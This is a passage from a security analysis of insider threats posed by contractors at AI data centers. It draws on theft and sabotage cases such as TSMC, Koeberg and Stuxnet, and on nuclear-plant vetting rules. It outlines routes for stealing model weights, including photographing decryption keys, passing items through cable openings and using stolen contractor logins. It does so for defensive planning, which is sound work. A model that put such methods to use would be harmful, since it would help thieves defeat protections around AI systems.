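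TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated them itself and went to the authorities in July 2025. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, and the two engineers with the laptops to three and two. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on July 30, making their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

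The court also fined the supplier, Tokyo Electron Taiwan, NT$150 million (about $4.8 million). Prosecutors had argued that the company failed to supervise Chen, and investigators found TSMC secrets still in its cloud storage. The parent company replied that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found any organizational involvement. The judge found that Chen acted mainly to "improve his personal work performance", according to AP's *Taiwan court sentences ex Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026). Background checks look for debts, convictions and foreign ties, so they are unlikely to identify a salesman with that motive.

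Two cheap controls would have made the TSMC theft harder. If employees had needed a fingerprint or a personal hardware key to log in, a borrowed password would not have been enough. A ban on phones wherever people open such files would have made the files harder to photograph, which network monitoring cannot detect.

Photographing a screen is a poor way to steal model weights. A screen of text shows perhaps 4,000 characters, so copying a terabyte would take about 250 million pictures. But a single picture can capture a password, a floor plan or the 32-byte key that decrypts the weights. A service engineer from an equipment maker who has old friends on the operator's staff is in much the same position as Chen.

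### Bombs in an unfinished nuclear plant

Koeberg, north of Cape Town, is Africa's only nuclear power station. In December 1982, as it neared start-up, four limpet mines exploded inside it. Rodney Wilkinson, a draftsman employed by contractors on the site, had planted them for the armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting the apartheid government. South Africa's Truth Commission (1999) accepted his account when it granted him amnesty.

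The amnesty decision is only a few paragraphs long and leaves out how Wilkinson got the mines in. Most of the detail comes from his 2018 and 2019 interviews with Carrim in *MK Special Operations Unit Project*. By then more than 35 years had passed, and he warned that he might "remember the Koeberg story as told rather than the reality".

Wilkinson worked at Koeberg twice, for different contractors. In his first job, which lasted 18 months, he designed molds for the concrete. The office kept a catalogue of the building plans, and a friend who ran the photocopier made him a copy. Wilkinson and his partner, Heather Gray, took the copy to Zimbabwe and gave it to the ANC, which asked him to carry out an attack himself. He went back to the same employment agent, pretended to be reluctant to return to Koeberg, and started work there again in July 1982.

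Nobody vetted Wilkinson either time, according to Mail & Guardian's *Hiccups in the holy of holies* (1995). He doubted that anyone looked into the people the many subcontractors hired. The ANC did check his background before trusting him, according to the political scientist van Wyk in *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (2015). She argues that a check by his employers would have revealed his opposition to nuclear power and his desertion from the army, during which he wrecked a military truck.

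Whether a background check would have flagged Wilkinson depends on the kind of check. The army never prosecuted him, so a search for criminal convictions would have missed his desertion. An investigator would have needed to read his military records or talk to his friends, several of whom had discussed sabotaging the plant with him. A check before his second job would have had a better chance than one before his first. Wilkinson said he took the first job because he needed the money and became more opposed to nuclear power as he learned about it, and by the second job he had also spent well over a year in Zimbabwe.

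The gate guards had the last good opportunity to stop Wilkinson. He practiced smuggling by driving in with wine bottles, and he estimated that the guards searched him about once in six months. A guard once caught him drunk on smuggled vodka and far outside the area his badge allowed, but a security officer who knew him from the squash club let him go with a warning. He later brought the mines in one at a time, hidden in his car, and locked them in his desk. He had to pass through an airlock and change his clothes to reach the clean area around the reactors, so he pushed the mines through openings in the pipe tunnels and collected them on the other side.

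Koeberg's managers tightened security after two intrusions and a fire earlier in 1982, according to Van Wyk. A senior executive later claimed that they had predicted the likely date of an attack. On his way to plant the second mine, Wilkinson saw one of the extra guards watching him and took the mine to another target instead. The explosions injured nobody, as far as published accounts show, but repairs cost close to 500 million rand and the plant started up 18 months late.

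South Africa's energy minister, Piet du Plessis, said watertight security was very difficult with about 5,000 people on the Koeberg site. Some 450 of them worked in the first reactor's containment building, a controlled area, and another 4,400 worked around the second reactor, which was not controlled. Abilene has had more workers than Koeberg, and an AI developer could offer the same excuse.

Frequent searches at the gate would have helped at Koeberg, and so would a rule that sent every badge violation to someone who did not know the offender. Background checks would have helped less, because they would have had to uncover so much. In a data center, the openings where cables and coolant lines enter the data hall pose the same risk as the pipe openings at Koeberg. Scanning people at the door protects very little if someone can pass a parcel through the wall.

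### Spyware in a bank and a uranium plant

In 2004 thieves tried to transfer about £229 million out of the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank. They used passwords captured with keyloggers, which are hidden programs or devices that record what a person types. RAND lists the case as an example of physical access and says that attackers "posing as overnight janitors" installed the keyloggers, but the account given at the trial was different.

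Kevin O'Donoghue, a security supervisor at the bank, let the hackers in. Marc Kirby, the detective who led the investigation, told The Register (2009) that O'Donoghue repeatedly smuggled two men into the office. Somebody had also turned down the cameras' sensitivity so that they did not record the trading floor. A news report archived by News Sniffer says the two men arrived at reception in the early evening and one of them asked for O'Donoghue. They did not need to disguise themselves as cleaners because he was expecting them.

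RAND's version may come from guesses made before the trial. eWEEK wrote in its early coverage that it was unclear how the keyloggers had got onto the computers. The mistake matters because a bank that believed RAND's version would screen its cleaners more carefully, but not its security desk staff.

According to iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist*, O'Donoghue had no known criminal history, so a criminal record check would have found nothing. But people had heard him bragging in pubs about his role at the bank, and the gang recruited him specifically for this job. He and the two hackers pleaded guilty, and the hackers got three and a half years each.

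The jury heard that the thieves came back days after the first visit to collect the passwords and then attempted more than 20 transfers. The transfers failed because the thieves had filled in the order forms wrongly. Finextra's *Hackers accused of £229m Sumitomo fraud plot* adds that staff uncovered the plot when they noticed that someone had tampered with their computers.

The bank was vulnerable because one person could admit visitors and had influence over the guards who might have questioned them. Sending camera alarms and visitor records to a second team, outside the building and under a different manager, would have made O'Donoghue's part much harder. Data centers usually hire their guards from outside firms, so AI developers have to worry about the guard company as well as other contractors.

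Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, is the best-known case of code carried into a guarded plant. The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, so somebody had to bring the software to them. According to RAND, Yahoo News reported in 2019 that the attackers had set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant. The mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into the control systems or into an engineer's machine.

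Later reports differ on who he was and what he brought. The 2019 account described an Iranian engineer, recruited by Dutch intelligence, who posed as a mechanic. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* named a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, who worked for a transport company in Dubai and died in a motorcycle accident in 2009. The paper linked the software to water pumps he had installed, but security specialists doubted that a pump could have carried it. Both accounts rely largely on unnamed intelligence sources. No court has tested either, and neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged the operation.

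The accounts do agree that an intelligence service used someone who had a technical reason to be there. RAND adds that the operation also attacked five of the plant's suppliers, so Iran could have stopped it at the suppliers as well as at the plant's gate. If the front companies existed, a check on the mechanic's employer would have found registered businesses with a plausible history. Inspecting everything he plugged in would have been more likely to catch the attack, especially if the plant had lent visiting technicians its own clean laptops and drives. Any private company can refuse to let visitors connect their own equipment to protected machines, even though few can see through a cover that a state has spent years building.

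### Entry with a contractor's password

Thieves robbed the US retailer Target remotely in 2013. According to a 2014 US Senate committee staff report, they used a login stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor. Fazio said that it used its connection to Target for billing, contracts and project management, and that it did not remotely control any cooling equipment. The breach is therefore misleadingly described when RAND and others write that the thieves got into the network through Target's heating and cooling system.

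From there the intruders reached the checkout systems. They took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people. RAND's figure of 110 million customers adds these two groups together, although they overlap. Target's security software raised alarms during the attack, but nobody acted on them in time.

Nobody at Fazio is known to have misused their access. The contractor was careless at most, and background checks on all its technicians would not have helped. A second login step, such as a code from a separate device, would have made the stolen password useless on its own. Stronger separation between the billing portal and the checkout network would have contained the damage even if the thieves got in.

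A data center under construction has dozens of accounts like Fazio's. Subcontractors, many of them small firms with nobody in charge of computer security, log in to submit invoices, download drawings and book deliveries. Their accounts should not give access to the weights, but a thief could use them to learn where the cameras are or to add a name to the visitor list.

RAND also describes how hackers based in China used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to break into the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency. They accessed tens of millions of records from the SF-86, the questionnaire for security clearance applicants, which asks about debts, relatives abroad, drug use and past crimes. A company that vets thousands of tradespeople collects similar records on a smaller scale, and a thief could use them to identify workers who might be open to bribery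 or blackmail.

### Strangers hired for a single act

RAND points out that when a site is easy to break into, an intelligence service can hire local criminals anonymously, at almost no risk to itself. It does not have to train an agent or place one in a job. It can also lie about who it is. Someone who would never work for a foreign government might do a favor for someone posing as a journalist, a rival company or a customer with a new product to test.

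Recent prosecutions in Europe show that states can hire people cheaply for one-off jobs. In March 2024 several men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who was about 20 and lived in Leicestershire, had arranged for them to do it after making contact with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, over the messaging app Telegram. In October 2025 a judge at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison.

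Two months after the Leyton fire, a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors linked the attack to Russian military intelligence and said he had expected €10,000 and a used BMW in return. In 2025, a Lithuanian court sentenced him to three years and four months.

These recruits had no special access, and their targets were an industrial unit and a furniture store. The two cases are good evidence that strangers will commit a serious crime for modest pay, but weaker evidence that they could get into a guarded data hall. An intelligence service that wanted something from inside one would look for someone who already had a badge. That worker might never learn who was paying, and the task could be much smaller than arson, such as taking a photograph, leaving a door unlocked, or plugging in one of the $180 cables that Nevo described.

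Construction sites suit this kind of recruitment because many workers share job tips and complaints in online groups that outsiders can join. An entry check comes too early to catch it, so it is more useful to limit what a single unsupervised act can expose and to give workers an easy way to report a strange offer without losing their job.

### What is known about AI companies

The publicly known losses at AI companies involve people other than construction and maintenance contractors. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade secrets theft and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he took hundreds of confidential documents about AI chip technology to build a startup in China. Ding had access to the documents through his work, and the case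 did not concern model weights.

RAND's examples of leaked weights are a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both companies had already given the files to selected outsiders, so nobody had to enter a data center to get them.

RAND cites a break-in at a Chicago data center, the fourth there in two years, in which intruders overpowered a guard and stole server equipment. The intruders were burglars rather than contractors. RAND puts the loss at thousands of dollars of equipment and doesn't mention the data.

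The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Abilene's first building has operated for little more than a year, so trade workers have had little time to steal weights there. A successful thief would have no reason to publicize the theft, and the company might not notice it or might tell only the government.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Six well-documented cases over four decades cannot show that contractors rarely commit breaches, thefts or sabotage, because the number of known cases depends on how many acts took place and what share of them came to light, and both are unknown. Six known cases imply about 12 acts if half of all acts become public, but about 600 if only 1% do.

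Some kinds of act are also more likely to be discovered than others. An explosion is obvious at once, but the owner of a copied file may never notice, because the original is still there. Known cases therefore probably overstate how common sabotage is relative to copying, and stealing weights is a form of copying. Even after an obvious attack, investigators may not find the culprit. Koeberg's operator looked into a possible link with a German terrorist group, and nobody has publicly identified the person who sabotaged the Belgian reactor Doel 4 in 2014.

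| Case | Time from the act to its discovery | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Oakley | About three months | The intended buyer told the FBI |
| TSMC | Nearly two years after the first request | The company's own investigation |
| Koeberg | None for the explosions; about 13 years before the public learned Wilkinson's name | The explosions; later, a newspaper |
| Sumitomo Mitsui | Probably weeks | Staff noticed tampering with their computers |
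| Natanz | About three years, if press accounts of the timing are right | An outside security company found the software |
| Target | About a month | The Justice Department warned the company |

Of these six owners, only TSMC is known to have uncovered the breach through its own formal investigation. Oakley might have kept the stolen parts indefinitely if he had not telephoned an embassy. A more careful thief in his position would not appear in the table, so the known cases over-represent people who made mistakes.

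Larger datasets have similar problems. RAND cites a set of more than 20,000 publicly reported data breaches in the United States, of which almost 12% involved some physical element. That is about 2,400 breaches, so physical access is not an unusual route. RAND cautions that the source may define "physical" differently. The percentage also doesn't separate contractors from burglars, and it excludes undiscovered breaches.

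Even a record with no thefts would not rule out a meaningful risk of theft. Suppose an operator knew for certain that nobody had stolen anything during the roughly 20 million hours of work at Abilene, which is 10,000 worker-years at 2,000 hours a year. Under a standard statistical rule, after zero events in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The limit here is 3 thefts per 10,000 worker-years, or 1.5 a year at a site with 5,000 workers. If the operator knew only that it had detected no thefts, and could expect to detect one in ten, the limit would rise to 15 a year.

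Those limits are far above any sensible guess about the real rate. A clean record could rule out only rates above them, and Abilene's record can rule out even less, because workers did many of those hours before any weights were on the site.

Case histories also make it hard to judge controls, because the published cases are mostly failures. A bombing prevented by a search at the gate gets little attention, and a worker who gives up after failing a background check leaves no court record. The published cases can therefore make a control look worse than it is. They also don't show how often people at other sites try to steal. Even if a count of destroyed parts would have caught Oakley, the cases are not enough to determine whether the same count would be worth its cost at a hundred other sites.

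An AI developer choosing its controls now can learn more from these cases by looking at what one worker could do alone. Oakley could remove parts without anyone counting them, Wilkinson could drive past a gate where cars were seldom searched, and O'Donoghue could bring in his own visitors. A developer can look for the same weaknesses at its own site without knowing how many of its workers would exploit them.

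## Background checks before a worker is admitted

Nobody vetted Wilkinson before he carried his bombs into Koeberg. Oakley stole classified parts at Oak Ridge even though the government had vetted him. An operator choosing a background check has to consider which people it would stop and how many honest workers it would turn away.

US nuclear power plants are the closest working model for an AI data center. Companies rather than the government run most of them. Every 18 to 24 months, each reactor shuts down for refueling and needs hundreds of outside electricians, welders and pipefitters for a few weeks. Anyone who will move around the plant unsupervised must first pass a set of checks called access authorization.

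### The checks at a nuclear plant

Section 73.56 of the federal nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, requires a plant's owner to have "high assurance" that each person is trustworthy and reliable. A contractor may collect much of the background information, but only the owner can grant access.

The process starts with the applicant's signed consent. Applicants can see what the investigators find and correct mistakes. They can also withdraw, but other plants will be able to see that they did. Lying on the personal history form or leaving out an earlier denial is enough reason to refuse an applicant.

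The investigators then confirm the applicant's identity. They check that the Social Security number belongs to the applicant and that foreign nationals have the immigration status they claim, and they compare the fingerprint results with the claimed identity. In February 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, announced guidance that lets owners weigh "an accumulation of information" when the usual confirmation of immigration status is unavailable.

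The employment history check covers the past three years. For the latest year, investigators question every employer, however short the job. For the two years before that, they need to question only the main employer in each month. They must also find out what the applicant did while unemployed. If an employer doesn't answer within three business days, the investigators record that and look for another source. The check probably takes a long time for a pipefitter who had six employers last year. Applicants who list military service must disclose how it ended and any disciplinary action. This requirement might have exposed Wilkinson's desertion, but only if his service fell within the three years.

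The next check is a full credit report, which can reveal heavy debts or someone else's use of the same Social Security number. If an applicant has lived abroad and has less than seven years of US credit history, the investigators must try to get financial records from the other country. They also talk to references, who can't be close relatives or members of the applicant's household.

The owner gets the applicant's criminal record through a fingerprint search. Section 73.56 contains no list of disqualifying crimes. The reviewing official, an employee of the owner, reads the whole record and judges whether it makes the applicant less trustworthy.

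The psychological assessment is a standardized written test. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist decides in advance which scores lead to an interview. Reactor operators, armed guards, network administrators and people who search for contraband always get an interview. Most tradespeople meet a psychologist only if their scores look unusual. Applicants also take a drug test and learn to report worrying behavior in colleagues, but those measures matter mostly after a worker is inside.

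The reviewing official can refuse someone as soon as a serious problem appears, but can't admit anyone until every part of the check is complete. The information expires after 30 days. For the most sensitive areas of the plant, a manager must also approve a list of people who need to go in, and renew it at least every 31 days. A data center could do the same for each data hall, taking workers who had finished their part of the job off the list at each renewal.

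US nuclear plants tell refused applicants the grounds, and applicants can submit more information and ask for an impartial internal review. They stay outside during the review. They also can't enter the protected area of any other US nuclear plant, even with an escort, until they have passed the full initial process. An AI developer could easily copy this rule. Without it, a foreman short of workers could bring in a rejected electrician as an escorted visitor.

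The people who run background checks must pass them too. If an outside firm does the screening, the owner must audit it about once a year and keep the right to visit unannounced. These rules matter at a site like Abilene, which has about 90 subcontractors, because a clerk who falsely marks workers as cleared could let many of them in.

### Changes to the nuclear rules in 2026

The NRC amended section 73.56 in March 2026 to cover some newer kinds of reactor. In June it proposed larger changes in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), responding to a presidential order to reduce the burden of its rules. Under the proposal:

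- owners would still check credit at the start but would no longer repeat the check every three or five years;
- the specific steps for confirming identity would move from the regulation into guidance;
- owners that subscribe to an FBI service that reports new arrests could repeat criminal record checks less often;
- audits of outside screening firms would take place every two years.

Comments on the proposal closed on July 27. It does not appear to have become final by early December, so the existing checks still apply. On October 28, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the first major reactor rule completed under the order was a different one.

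The NRC estimates that the whole package, which covers much more than background checks, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the rule's real purpose was to save plant owners money. Yearly baseline security inspections will also fall from 287 hours to between 149 and 170, and the NRC will retire its separate procedure for inspecting access authorization, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). An AI company that wants nuclear-grade vetting should write the individual checks into its contracts rather than refer to the federal rule, which could be weaker in a year.

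Dropping the repeat credit checks seems reasonable, since the NRC says they have added little and that new arrests and colleagues' reports are better warnings. The change to identity checks is more worrying. The NRC says it can accept more flexibility partly because owners will keep sending workers' details to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, but a search for a false name is unlikely to find the person using it.

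The proposal would also let the full program of checks start later. At present it must be running before nuclear fuel enters the protected area. The NRC wants to move that deadline to just before the first fuel is loaded into the reactor, as it allowed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2021. It argues that fresh fuel is no more dangerous in storage on site than in transit. Under either rule, the workers who build a new plant get only lighter pre-employment screening.

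An AI developer could similarly start full vetting just before loading the weights. The comparison with fuel is imperfect, though, because a recording device hidden in a wall earlier can still be there when the weights arrive.

Some new reactors get a lighter screening program with no psychological assessment, described in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*. The NRC now proposes to extend it to any plant whose owner can show that saboteurs could not succeed even if nobody tried to stop them. A data center operator could apply the same reasoning to a building that will never hold valuable weights.

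### Admitting a crew for a few weeks

Section 73.56 lets plant owners rely on each other's checks and shortens the process for people who were recently inside a plant. Otherwise, many workers would spend longer getting approved for each refueling than doing the job. A worker who has been away for 30 days or less needs only a new consent form, an updated personal history and an identity check. After a gap of up to a year, the owner must also check recent employment, but has up to five business days after the worker starts to finish. A gap of more than a year requires a new psychological assessment, and after three years the worker must repeat the full process.

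Owners share the results through the Personnel Access Data System (PADS). *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing*, by the industry supplier Areva, traces the system to a group of utilities in the early 1980s. The utilities agreed on rules in 1988, had the system running by 1989, and handed it to the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group, in 1994. The database records that a worker passed a background check, along with fitness-for-duty information, training and radiation doses.

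Sharing works only if "passed" means the same thing everywhere, so members of PADS sign an agreement to follow a common guideline, NEI 03-01. NEI (2014) organized the guideline around data sharing, and the NRC's draft guide, *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants*, continues to endorse it. NEI's *EB 16-26a* aims to standardize the process further for outside crews, which the industry calls "supplemental workers". An owner that discovers something that casts doubt on a worker must also, on the same day, tell every other plant where that person has access.

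A 2018 lawsuit gives some idea of how useful the database is. The parent company of Florida Power & Light had left NEI and was about to lose access to PADS shortly before an outage at its St. Lucie plant. The utility sued to keep its access, complaining that plants without PADS are "forced to start from scratch" with each applicant, according to Courthouse News. It had a strong reason to stress the inconvenience, but it did consider access important enough to sue over. The utility lost, and *Nuclear Trade Group Gets Quick Win In Database Access Suit*, a news report reposted on NukeWorker, quotes the judge's finding that the agreement limited PADS to current NEI members.

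Data center operators could build something similar. It would suit their workforce, because crews move from one campus to the next and many sites use the same electrical and mechanical contractors. If 60% of a site's 5,000 workers had passed the same checks at another member's site within the past year, the operator would have to run only 2,000 full checks. A worker refused at one campus also couldn't simply apply to the next under the same name.

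Nuclear plants share results under a federal rule that sets the checks and requires owners to disclose refusals. AI developers and cloud companies would find this harder because they have no such rule and compete with each other. They would need to write a common standard, let outsiders audit it, and decide who can join. The Florida case is a good reason to keep membership separate from any trade group.

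Mistakes would also do more damage in a shared database, because one wrong entry could shut an electrician out of the whole industry. Section 73.56 guards against one such mistake by barring owners from reporting a suspension as a refusal when the only reason for it is late paperwork. The owner must also clear the worker's record once the check comes back clean. A data center version of the database should also store only results and dates, so that a theft like the one from the Office of Personnel Management would expose less. Whether private companies may share even the results is partly a legal question.

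### Lighter checks for grid and port workers

Few data center operators would put a drywall installer through the full nuclear process, and other industries use much lighter checks. In the power industry, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has a standard, CIP-004, for people with unescorted access to the grid's more important control systems. The utility confirms the person's identity and searches for criminal records from the past seven years, covering where the person lives now and anywhere they lived for six months or more. It sets its own criteria for judging what it finds and repeats the check at least every seven years.

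A contractor can do the check itself if the utility verifies that the contractor followed the same steps. CIP-004 does not require credit reports, interviews with employers or psychological tests. O'Donoghue, the Sumitomo security supervisor, would have passed the check because he had no known criminal history. CIP-004 also says that when someone's job ends, the utility must remove their access within 24 hours. This rule is worth copying on construction sites because people leave them so often.

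US port workers need a Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) to enter secure areas without an escort. The Transportation Security Administration compares their fingerprints with FBI records, checks their immigration status and searches terrorist watch lists for them. A few crimes, such as espionage, bar an applicant permanently, while many others count only if they are recent. The card costs about $125 and lasts five years, and the agency advises people to apply at least 60 days before they need it. Because the worker carries the card from job to job, port operators don't have to repeat the check.

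The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested the port cards in 2011. Its investigators got into ports with counterfeit cards, real cards obtained by fraud, and made-up reasons for their visit. In 2013 the GAO added that the government had still not shown that the program improved security, and in 2016 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general criticized how the background checks dealt with fraud. These evaluations are ten years old or more, and parts of the program have probably improved since. A more thorough background check would not have stopped the counterfeit cards, because the failure to detect them happened at the gate. A data center that accepts a card issued elsewhere needs to confirm with the issuer that it is genuine and still valid, and to check that the person holding it is its owner.

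The British government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises companies on physical and personnel security. Its guidance for data center owners, *People risks for owners* (2023), recommends the same measures for contractors as for the owner's staff. Where that is impossible, the owner should assess the risk and choose other measures to make up the difference. The depth of screening depends on the role, but the minimum is a check of identity and the right to work.

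NPSA gives several reasons to worry about contractors in particular. Companies often hire them in a hurry and are tempted to skip checks for a short job. Their income can be irregular, they may feel little loyalty to the site, and they may work for a competitor at the same time. Some have their contracts renewed for years without anyone screening them again. This is more likely with a chiller technician than with a roofer.

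| Scheme | What it checks | Repeat | Cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear access authorization | Identity, three years of employment, credit, references, criminal record, psychological test | Criminal record and credit every five years; every three for critical jobs | No set price; the most work per person |
| CIP-004 (grid) | Identity, seven years of criminal records | Seven years | No set price; commercial searches typically cost tens of dollars and take days |
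| TWIC (ports) | Fingerprints, criminal record, immigration status, watch lists | Five years | About $125; apply 60 days ahead |
| NPSA advice | Identity and right to work at least; more for riskier roles | Regular review, no fixed interval | Depends on the role |

The cheapest scheme here that includes a fingerprint search costs $125 per worker, which is little compared with an electrician's wages. Checking 5,000 workers would cost $625,000. The 60-day wait is more of a problem when electricians are scarce.

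### False documents at Y-12

All of these schemes depend on knowing who the applicant is. In 2005 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that 16 foreign construction workers had used false documents to enter Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, more than once. The inspector general's staff also found unprotected papers marked "Official Use Only" in a construction trailer that the workers could enter. The agency responsible for the plant said there was no evidence that the workers had obtained sensitive information.

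The workers seem to have wanted construction jobs, and nobody accused them of spying, but a planted insider could have got in the same way. Y-12 had far more security than a commercial building site and still admitted people on papers that nobody had properly verified. An operator that relies on its contractors' eligibility checks, like those at Abilene, runs a similar risk.

Inspecting documents more closely helps only a little, because a good forgery passes inspection. Checking with the issuer works better, which is why section 73.56 makes owners validate the Social Security number and immigration status. Someone using a real person's number may still get through. A fingerprint check will reveal a different name if the police or an earlier employer recorded the same person's prints before, but it won't help with a first-time applicant who has no record.

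Whoever the workers were, they should not have been able to reach the papers in the trailer. Securing papers is a separate measure from vetting workers, and it costs less.

### Five sensitivity levels in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues propose vetting that is closer to a government clearance. A company would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it gives to the weights and to the systems that protect them. The obligations increase with the level:

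| Level | Vetting | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form; interviews with the person and references | Also to give notice of travel and follow two-person approval rules |
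| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Disclosure form; interviews with the person and references | Also to special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modeled on the questionnaire for US government clearances. Everyone fills it in, even at SenL-1. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, far more often than a nuclear plant does. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring finds a problem.

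The rescreening would matter for a maintenance technician who services the same chillers for six years, but it would hardly affect construction workers. If the average stay at Abilene was about 42 weeks, most construction workers there would have left before even a 13-month check came due.

Private vetting is much weaker than the government's. Lying on the government's SF-86 is a federal crime, whereas someone who lies to a private employer mostly risks losing the job. Government investigators can also consult intelligence and police files that companies can't see. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be enough against a capable state. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, access to government information or new laws. They also haven't settled how to screen people from outside the United States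 to an equivalent standard.

Only SenL-5 allows unescorted entry to areas that handle the weights, so a trade worker with any lower level needs an escort, just like one with no vetting. Few operators will want to give an outside electrician the same clearance as the custodians of the weights, so the draft relies on escorts for trade workers. Vetting them has the more modest purpose of keeping out people who should not be there even with an escort.

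### False alarms among 5,000 workers

Suppose a site has 5,000 workers, 2 of whom are hostile, and a background check flags half of the hostile workers and 2% of the others. The check would flag 1 hostile worker and about 100 innocent ones, and the site would admit the other hostile worker. Even a check that caught both would flag about 50 innocent workers for each hostile one. These figures are assumed because nobody knows the real ones, but when hostile workers are so rare, it is hard to avoid flagging far more innocent workers than hostile ones.

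The National Academies worked through a similar problem in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detector tests for the Energy Department. They imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and assumed the test was more accurate than they expected in practice. The result depended on how suspicious a reading had to be for someone to fail.

| Screening | Hostile people caught | Hostile people missed | Innocent people flagged |
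|---|---|---|---|
| Background check, 5,000 workers | 1 | 1 | About 100 |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies, 10,000 employees | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Polygraph set to spare innocent people, 10,000 employees | 2 | 8 | About 40 |

The Academies concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. An advantage of background checks is that their results are easier to verify. An investigator can find out whether a conviction belongs to the applicant or to someone with the same name, but has no comparable way to check a nervous reading on a polygraph.

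The operator could interview the 101 people the check flagged. Suppose an interview correctly identifies 80% of hostile people and wrongly rejects 5% of innocent ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first check. About 5 innocent workers would lose their jobs instead of 100. At four hours per person, the interviews would take one investigator about ten weeks. The two stages together would catch 40% of hostile workers, compared with 50% for the first check alone. That seems worthwhile on a site that can't find enough electricians, as long as flagged workers stay away from the weights until someone has interviewed them.

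The 2% figure also doesn't show the large differences between the parts of a check. A Social Security number that belongs to someone else is rare among honest applicants and is a strong reason to stop. Debt is common, and if a credit check flagged 10% of honest workers, about 500 people would need a second look. Irregular income, one of NPSA's risk factors, is even less useful for choosing between applicants, because a large share of construction workers have it.

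If someone recruits both hostile workers only after they start work, the check catches neither but still flags about 100 people. A manager can therefore learn almost nothing about the danger to the site from the number of flags, and rejecting 100 applicants does not show that the check stopped anyone dangerous.

For most construction workers, it makes sense to run only the checks that produce few false alarms, which are confirming identity with the issuer and searching criminal records by fingerprint. The full set of checks is easier to justify for the much smaller group who will work near the racks once the weights are there. If that group is 300 people, a 2% error rate would wrongly flag about 6 of them, few enough for an investigator to interview each one properly before the weights arrive.

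## Monitoring workers' reliability after they are admitted

A background check misses anything that changes after it is finished, and US nuclear rules allow up to five years between criminal record checks. Nuclear plants and weapons programs therefore keep assessing people after admitting them, relying heavily on colleagues to notice and report changes. A colleague of Sharif Mobley, a contract laborer, noticed a change in him but apparently told nobody.

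### What Mobley's coworker knew

Mobley, an American, worked at six nuclear plants in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Maryland between 2002 and 2008. In March 2010, Yemeni authorities arrested him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Two members of Congress then asked the NRC's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, to review how plants decide whom to admit.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010) reports that he spent 76 weeks at the neighboring Salem and Hope Creek plants and two to four weeks at each of the other four. He had unescorted access but could not use the plants' computer systems or see restricted security information. Nobody appears to have publicly accused him of trying to harm a plant.

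It isn't clear when he changed. *Beef up nuclear employee screening*, a news story reposted by Electricity Forum, dates his alleged radicalization to 2006 and says he passed background checks as late as 2008. NRC managers told the auditors they had no evidence of radicalization before his last job at Salem and Hope Creek. If the news story is right, a repeat check missed a change that had already happened. If he changed during or after that last job, no check before he was admitted could have found anything, and only the people around him had a chance of noticing.

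After the arrest, an industry investigation found that Mobley had told coworkers they were brothers in the union, "but if a Holy War comes, look out". It also found that he had had unusual websites open on his own computer, including one with a picture of a mushroom cloud. An employee who had known him since 2002 was aware of this, but it came out only when investigators asked.

The coworker's silence is understandable, because the remark could have been a bad joke and strong religious belief is not a sign of danger. Nuclear plants train everyone with unescorted access to watch for worrying behavior in others, but the signs covered in the training were yawning, shaky hands, dizziness, temper outbursts and avoiding company. NRC inspectors told the auditors that the program was essentially meant to help people recognize substance abuse. A worker with this training would have known what to do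 about a drunk welder, but might not have known whether Mobley's remark was worth reporting. The recommendation on training is redacted in the published audit.

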